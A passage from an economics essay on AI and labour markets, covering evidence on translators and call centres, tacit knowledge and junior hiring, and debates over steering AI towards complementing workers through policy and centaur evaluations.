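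This evidence strongly supports the first half of the claim, that similarity leads to substitution. It supports the second half less strongly. People who build chatbots gained because clients wanted chatbots, which doesn't show that AI raises demand for every skill it lacks.

Translators faced competition from machines long before ChatGPT. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared nearly 700 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Where use of Google Translate rose by an extra percentage point, employment of translators grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimate that there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs without Google Translate. The number of translators still grew, as the number of telephone operators did in the 1920s, so national totals alone would have hidden the effect.

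Machine translation can also create work for people who don't translate. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that an early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. The feature did a translator's task, and exporters gained because their businesses needed translation.

### Call centres

Customer support has the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, after programming. By autumn 2026, worldwide call-centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

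In middle-income countries, call centres grew in line with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. They then stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes in customer service, such as better self-service websites. The data also come from Revelio, which relies heavily on online professional profiles, and these may not accurately reflect employment in poorer countries.

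Lower costs may do little to protect customer support jobs. The head of TaskUs, which runs call centres, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. Few customers will ring a helpline more often because each call costs the company less, whereas people bought more cloth when it became cheaper. The company could spend the savings on better support or keep them.

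AI might help some call centres abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist quoted by Fortune, suggests that better translation makes it easier to hire workers in other countries. Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries, which would fit such a shift. But call centres in middle-income countries have been weak, so any gain has probably been too small to prevent an overall fall.

Workers who leave call centres rarely move into the better-paid jobs that are growing. Among those who move to another kind of work, 10.8 per cent go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Many telephone operators had a similar experience after telephone exchanges switched to dial.

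### Why experience may protect workers

Exposure scores describe occupations, so a programmer aged 23 and one aged 45 receive the same score, though their knowledge may overlap with AI's to quite different degrees. Language models learn mainly from text, and much of what a new graduate knows is also in textbooks and manuals, which economists call codified knowledge. The older programmer may also know why the company's billing system fails at the end of each month, or which customers will change their minds about a new feature. Such tacit knowledge comes from practice and is often unwritten.

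Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by having a language model rate 7,514 job titles for their reliance on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older people's employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for tacit knowledge holds when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still limited.

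Some of the age gap could come from turnover alone. In the example of the firm that halves its hiring, junior employment falls three times as fast as experienced employment, even though the firm treats both groups alike. Exposed jobs also tend to require a degree, so young people enter them later and depend more on being hired at 22 to 25. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree. In occupations with few graduates, the gap extends to workers up to age 30, so experience may protect people less there.

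The Upwork results are harder to fit with this explanation, because strong track records did not protect freelancers. One possible reason is that clients often buy a finished piece of text from someone they barely know, so the knowledge an employee has of colleagues, customers and old decisions is worth little to them. If so, experience protects people mainly when an employer needs knowledge that AI can't get from the documents it has. That protection could weaken as firms record more of their work and give AI access to it.

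People gain tacit knowledge partly by doing junior work. If firms hire fewer beginners now, they may find fewer experienced people to hire in ten years, even if they still need such people to supervise AI. EconoTimes reports that the economist Claudia Sahm has asked where senior staff would come from if junior roles disappeared. A single firm has little reason to solve this problem, because competitors could later hire the beginners it paid to train.

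## Steering AI development towards complements

Some economists think firms have too little reason to buy AI that makes their workers more valuable, just as firms have little reason to train beginners whom rivals may hire away. They also think developers have too little reason to build such AI, and they want to steer AI towards complementing people. Much of their advice assumes that AI will complement people if its capabilities differ from theirs, but there is less evidence for this than for the claim that AI replaces people when their capabilities overlap.

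### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that researchers and companies have put too much effort into AI that imitates people in this way. As machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever controls the machines. They also lose political power, so they may be unable to vote themselves a share of the wealth later. People keep some bargaining power when AI augments them instead.

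Brynjolfsson also expects augmentation to create more value than automation, because it makes new products possible. He imagines an inventor automating every task in ancient Greece. The Greeks could have stopped working, but they would still have lived far worse than we do, because nobody had invented most of what we now buy.

Brynjolfsson blames three groups for the emphasis on imitation. Researchers treat matching people as the measure of success, executives find it easier to replace a worker than to redesign the work, and governments tax wages more heavily than capital. The top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. These rates exaggerate the difference, since companies have often already paid tax on the profits behind the gains. A bigger problem is that his advice depends on knowing which technologies will be complements, which he concedes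 in an endnote is hard in practice.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides untrained people through a repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for training and experience. The second suggests tests for a trained mechanic to run and helps with rare faults. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, a growing field with few experts.

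The first tool makes mechanics' expertise cheap. The second probably helps mechanics overall, but it also lets juniors compete with seniors for difficult repairs. Only the third is clearly good for workers, because almost nobody already does the work, so few people could lose from the competition. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise conclude that, among technologies in general, only those that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker. Several of their own examples may not meet this standard. For instance, Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halves the time engineers need to write a maintenance report, but there are no data on how it affected their pay.

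Their best-measured example comes from food delivery in China, where couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than hearing couriers with similar experience. In 2024 one platform gave them a chatbot that converts between speech and text. Their reviews became as good as those of hearing couriers, and they then outperformed them, probably because they had worked more hours and learned more.

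This example is a problem for the view that human-like AI should be avoided. The chatbot did something most couriers do for themselves, but it complemented these couriers because they couldn't do it. The same tool can overlap a lot with one worker's abilities and very little with a colleague's. The example doesn't show that couriers as a group gained, because some of the extra orders may otherwise have gone to other couriers.

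### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why profit-seeking firms might not want pro-worker AI even if it raises productivity. One concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because their knowledge is essential to a profitable product.

Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $30 in another job, where the work would be worth $30 to the employer. If a machine can do the present job for $35 an hour, the firm saves $5 by using it. But the economy loses $5, because it spends $35 on machinery to free up labour worth $30. The firm gains only because it no longer pays the worker's $10 premium over the other job. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms target automation at jobs that pay this kind of premium.

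Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. They build what customers buy, and the leading companies already have experience selling software that automates work. Many also aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to spend those years improving tools that assist workers such as electricians.

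The argument about wages describes a real market failure, but it applies only where workers earn a wage premium. Acemoglu and colleagues say their evidence about what developers are building is anecdotal. They also believe AGI is distant. If it is close, developers who ignore pro-worker tools may be right that those tools wouldn't stay useful for long.

### Steering or redistribution

Even if markets produce too much automation, a government could let developers build whatever adds most to output and then tax the winners. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that whether the government should steer technology instead depends on how much it loses when redistributing money, for example because taxes discourage work and investment.

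One hypothetical technology gives the owners of machines $120 and costs workers $20, raising total income by $100. A second gives workers $60 and owners nothing. If transfers cost nothing, the first is better, because the government can move $80 from owners to workers, leaving workers $60 better off and owners $40 better off. But if half of the money is lost in the transfer, owners would have to pay $160 to deliver $80, which is more than they gained. The second technology is then the only way to give workers $60 without leaving owners worse off. Owners break even under the first technology when one third of the money is lost.

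Now suppose AI has become so capable that the best worker-friendly technology would give workers only $10. To match that with the first technology, the government has to deliver $30 to workers. Even if half the money is lost, this costs owners $60 and leaves them with another $60. Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology lowers the value of labour, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but beyond some point governments should rely more on redistribution. Any remaining steering should aim more at improving people's lives than at raising their productivity at work.

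Brynjolfsson's worry about political power is a reason to steer before that threshold, because redistribution may be harder to win once workers are no longer needed. Another reason to steer is that people may value having a job. In *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek assumes that well-paid jobs are desirable either because work gives people meaning or because income support is politically difficult.

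The theory also shows how easily steering could go wrong. In one case in the 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, a technology changes how productive machines are relative to workers:

% change in (machines' pay ÷ workers' pay) ≈ ((σ − 1) / σ) × % change in (machines' productivity ÷ workers' productivity)

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. At σ = 2, a 10 per cent rise in machines' relative productivity raises their relative pay by about 5 per cent. At σ = 0.5, it lowers their relative pay by about 10 per cent, because workers are now the scarce ingredient. So where machines and workers are hard to substitute, subsidising tools that make workers more productive would reduce workers' share of income. A government would need to know σ before it could tell which technology to support.

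### Grants, purchases, taxes and worker voice

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies, including funding research into AI that helps people make good decisions without stopping them from learning. The US government invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they think is enough to make a difference. But companies spend far more, and industry hired almost 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Grants are more likely to solve problems that companies neglect than to change the direction of the largest models. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest prize competitions, in which the government backs several rival teams and accepts that most will fail.

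Governments can also use their power as customers. American public insurance programmes paid for 43 per cent of the country's health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. Medicare could, for example, pay for care that a nurse practitioner provides with help from an AI tool. This approach has worked quickly before. A 2009 law offered hospitals incentives to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that didn't, and the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade.

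That is good evidence that payments can spread a technology, but it doesn't show that they can make the technology complement staff. Medicare also paid radiologists extra to use mammogram software that led to more biopsies without detecting more cancers.

Changing taxes would affect every firm without requiring officials to choose which tools to encourage. Suppose a clerk costs $24 an hour before tax and software that does the same work costs $26. With a tax of 25 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on software, the clerk costs the firm $30 and the software $27.30, so the firm buys the software even though the clerk is cheaper to society. With a tax of 15 per cent on both, the clerk costs $27.60 and the software $29.90, so the firm keeps the clerk. Equal taxes would prevent this kind of wasteful automation, but they would not protect the clerk's job if the software cost $2 an hour, and the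 price of a given AI capability tends to fall.

Unions and other workers' organisations could bargain over which tools employers introduce, and could press for limits on AI surveillance. Workers often know better than managers which parts of their job they need help with. But workers may also use their influence to keep others out of their occupation. Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing rules so that nurses with AI tools can do some of doctors' work, and they note that the American Medical Association has for decades resisted giving nurse practitioners a larger role. Doctors are workers too, so giving workers more of a voice could make this reform harder.

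Acemoglu and colleagues cite no policy that has raised workers' pay by changing what AI developers build. Their precedents mostly concern older technologies, and their AI examples came from companies and agencies that wanted a better tool. The US patent office, for instance, introduced AI search in 2021, and almost 80 per cent of examiners had used it by June 2024. The tool finds documents similar to one the examiner has already judged relevant. It would make examiners' expertise more valuable if they used the time saved for deeper comparisons, but the office could also use it to get the same work done with fewer examiners.

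### Scoring a person and an AI together

AI developers compete on benchmarks, or standard tests, most of which test the AI alone. Researchers conventionally call a problem solved when an AI beats people without human help. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do a task together and receive a joint score.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* writes the score as:

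Y = f(K, L)

K is the amount of computing the AI may use, L is the minutes of human time, and Y is how well the pair performs. Testers can measure the AI alone by setting L to zero, or the person alone by setting K to zero. They can also measure how much one more minute of the person's time adds to Y.

Testing people and AI together can reveal problems that testing the AI alone would miss. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that maximizing an AI's own accuracy can make the team of person and AI perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong. They also cite a creative writing experiment by Chen and Chan in which a language model's effect depended on how people used it, which a test of the model alone would not have shown. Having the model comment on drafts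 brought non-experts closer to experts' quality, while having it write the first draft made experts' work worse, because they stuck too closely to its text.

The main drawback of testing AI with people is that researchers have to recruit participants, get ethical approval and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing the AI alone first, then with simulated people, and finally with real people shortly before release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on work from the labour market, discusses centaur evaluations and points to another complication: in one study, letting people give feedback reduced their trust in a system even when its accuracy improved.

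It also matters which number developers compete on. In the made-up table below, the person would score 60 without any AI.

| | AI alone | Person and AI | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 | 30 |

Model A ranks higher by joint score, although an employer who bought it would have little reason to keep the person. Model B ranks higher by what the person adds, but a developer could improve a model's rank on this measure by making the AI worse on its own. If Model B scored 40 alone and the pair still scored 80, the person's contribution would rise to 40 even though the work was no better. Centaur evaluations are therefore a good way to find out which AI helps people do a task well, but it is doubtful that they would protect those people's jobs.

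Few developers have had to make this choice. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its centaur evaluations are still in preparation, so there is no evidence yet on whether they change what companies build.

### Is "pro-worker" a property of the technology?

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that steering rests on a mistaken premise, because whether a tool helps workers depends on how demand changes across the economy, which nobody can predict from the tool alone. Fertiliser makes each farm worker more productive without taking over any of their tasks, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Smartphones don't imitate bank tellers, yet they probably eliminated more teller jobs than cash machines did.

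Tadepalli concludes that a body awarding grants or prizes could not certify a tool as pro-worker. That seems right for most tools, including the patent office's search software. But AI's effect on workers depends on the technology as well as the economy. Extra demand for a product can save jobs when a machine removes part of the labour needed to make it, but not when the machine removes all of it. Officials can sometimes tell which case applies by looking at the technology.

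Tadepalli accepts that taxes, antitrust enforcement and worker voice could do some good, but calls them redistribution under another name. This is only partly fair. In the example of the clerk and the software, equal taxes stopped the firm from choosing the more expensive option, which redistribution alone would not have done.

Gans argues that the pro-worker proposal's definition contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability tends to lower what that ability earns. Universal education reduced the advantage of being literate in the same way, yet few people call it bad for workers. Gans also argues that most of the nine policies don't clearly address a particular market failure. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this by identifying a market failure in which firms automate to avoid paying a wage premium, but building AI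 expertise in government, one of the nine policies, would not fix it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, go further and defend deliberately automating human tasks. They argue that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. Navigation software replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which helped anybody with a car and a phone do the job. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by at least 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, as ride-hailing apps spread. Their average annual earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for all workers, though part-time driving may explain some of that fall. Experienced drivers were probably worse off, while many newcomers preferred driving to the other work they could get.

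This argument depends on how many people already have the skill that AI automates, according to an article by Agrawal and colleagues from the Rotman School of Management. If everybody in the market has the skill, automating it doesn't allow anyone new to do the work, and wages can fall as Brynjolfsson fears. If many people lack it, total labour income can rise even though more workers compete. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want policymakers to judge AI by its results and ask whose tasks it automates. This is sound advice for an evaluation, but it gives developers less guidance before they build a system.

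AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) argues that governments should not try to steer AI towards complementing workers, because technology's effects on jobs are uncertain and depend on millions of business decisions. But this uncertainty also makes current policy hard to defend, since existing taxes and health payments already influence those decisions.

### Keeping AI weak on purpose

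If AI complemented workers because its abilities differed from theirs, the most direct way to steer it would be to leave it bad at what people do well. This is difficult with general-purpose models because developers don't build in each ability separately. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI acquires capabilities nobody engineered. A model that learns to write to clients from millions of letters also learns much of what it needs to calm an angry client. A developer could train it to refuse such work, but customers could then switch to a rival.

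Withholding an ability from AI also means giving up economic gains. In Ide and Talamàs's example with ten machines per person, the machines' owners gain 1.80 for every 0.36 that workers lose when AI improves where it lags. A government could fully compensate the workers from the owners' gain even if it lost up to 80 per cent of the money in the transfer. The model exaggerates the gain by assuming that prices never fall, but transfers would still have to be very wasteful before holding AI back was the better policy in this example.

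Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using the same technology, and they don't ask developers to withhold abilities. They praise an assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work and checks the results, and they criticise the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ very little technically. This is a problem for their approach because an employer could turn the first into the second without asking the developer.

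How people use a given model can also change quickly. Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic classified 52 per cent of tasks on its Claude models as augmenting in 2026, up from 47 per cent in 2025. Steele and Cruz (2026) find in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that, among jobs where people use Claude heavily, those where they use it more as a complement pay slightly more. They warn that this pattern may not last, because it depends on what becomes normal in each field. The pay difference may also just reflect that well-paid jobs contain more work that Claude can't yet do alone.

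### How long do AI's weak spots last?

An ability that can reasonably seem to separate people from AI may not do so for long. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve every puzzle, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard set-up. The gap suggests that some of the remaining weakness lay in the software around the model, which engineers can change faster than the model.

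Most of this gap closed in eight months. Hospitals took years to adopt electronic records, even with payments for adopting them and penalties for not doing so, and a university degree takes three or four years. A purchasing programme or course designed around something AI does badly could be out of date before it finished.

The weaknesses that are most valuable to fix will probably disappear first. Ethan Mollick explains in *The Shape of AI* that a single weakness can stop AI from doing a whole job, so AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding it back. Models improved rapidly at mathematics once their poor results became an obvious obstacle. Similarly, AI could summarise a book long before it could make good slides about it, but better image generation then removed much of that obstacle at once. The more an employer has to pay for the one thing AI can't do, the more a developer can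 earn by fixing it. A reader of Mollick's essay suggested that laboratories could instead aim for abilities that complement people's, but they would be giving up some of their most profitable improvements.

Other weaknesses may last longer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable work and on open-ended work. A plausible cause is that developers can train a model on millions of puzzles or proofs because a computer can check each answer. Nobody can check as quickly whether a manager handled a quarrel well or whether a research question was worth asking. ARC-AGI-3 tests verifiable work, so the speed of progress on it is little evidence of how fast AI will improve at open-ended work.

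AI does lag on open-ended work, but it is risky to plan a career or a policy around that gap. People can make open-ended work easier to check by breaking it into parts or collecting experts' ratings, and developers have a strong incentive to pay for this. Researchers also measure open-ended work less often and less precisely, so AI could improve at it before anyone notices.

Some obstacles have little to do with ability. Mollick describes a project in which researchers used AI to reproduce and update 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years of human labour. The AI was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't email the original scientists to ask for unpublished data. Giving it an email account could remove that obstacle. But even with better AI, a drug trial would still need real patients, who take time to respond to treatment. Kapoor and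 colleagues likewise expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

### Advice that doesn't depend on overlap

Developers who want to help workers could start by looking for work that people want to do but lack the means to do. The deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers in China needed a way to make phone calls, and AlphaFold gave biologists starting points for studying proteins whose shape was unknown. Developers can check for such a need by asking prospective users what they would do with the tool that they can't do now. If the answer is the same work with fewer staff, the tool may still be worth building, but nobody should expect it to raise wages.

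Acemoglu and colleagues make their most persuasive case for health care and education on these grounds. They are developing a tool that would identify what each pupil finds difficult and suggest small groups and lesson plans to the teacher. Schools might then hire more teachers to run the groups, or they might use fewer teachers to get the same results as before. If the tool works, some pupils will get help they previously lacked, even if the prediction that schools will hire more teachers is wrong. A tool designed only to avoid competing with teachers would not necessarily help pupils in that case.

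Developers can also build AI that shares unfinished work, flags uncertainty and requests missing information. In the Turing Valley model, people earn more when they and an AI can combine partial solutions, but they also have more to lose when the AI later improves in its weak areas. Centaur evaluations would help by showing whether a person and an AI combine their knowledge or merely take turns. They should compare the pair with both the person alone and the AI alone, because a pair can do worse than the better of the two, as the chest X-ray experiment showed.

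A third kind of work stays with people for reasons other than ability. Chess audiences want to watch people, and courts want a person to certify a transcript. Better AI doesn't directly weaken these reasons, so they may persist even after AI matches people's skill. But tastes change, and lawmakers can repeal rules. Lawmakers should also ask whether each rule protects the public or only the people who already do the job, since requiring a person to sign a report raises the price for everyone who needs one.

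None of this would guarantee good wages if AI became better and cheaper than people at most work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, compare scenarios with different rates of productivity growth, job loss and inequality, and particularly value policies that would work in several of them. Income support for people who lose their jobs is one candidate, since it costs little if few people need it. Wider ownership of capital is another, since it would give people a share of AI's profits whether AI had replaced them or made them more productive.
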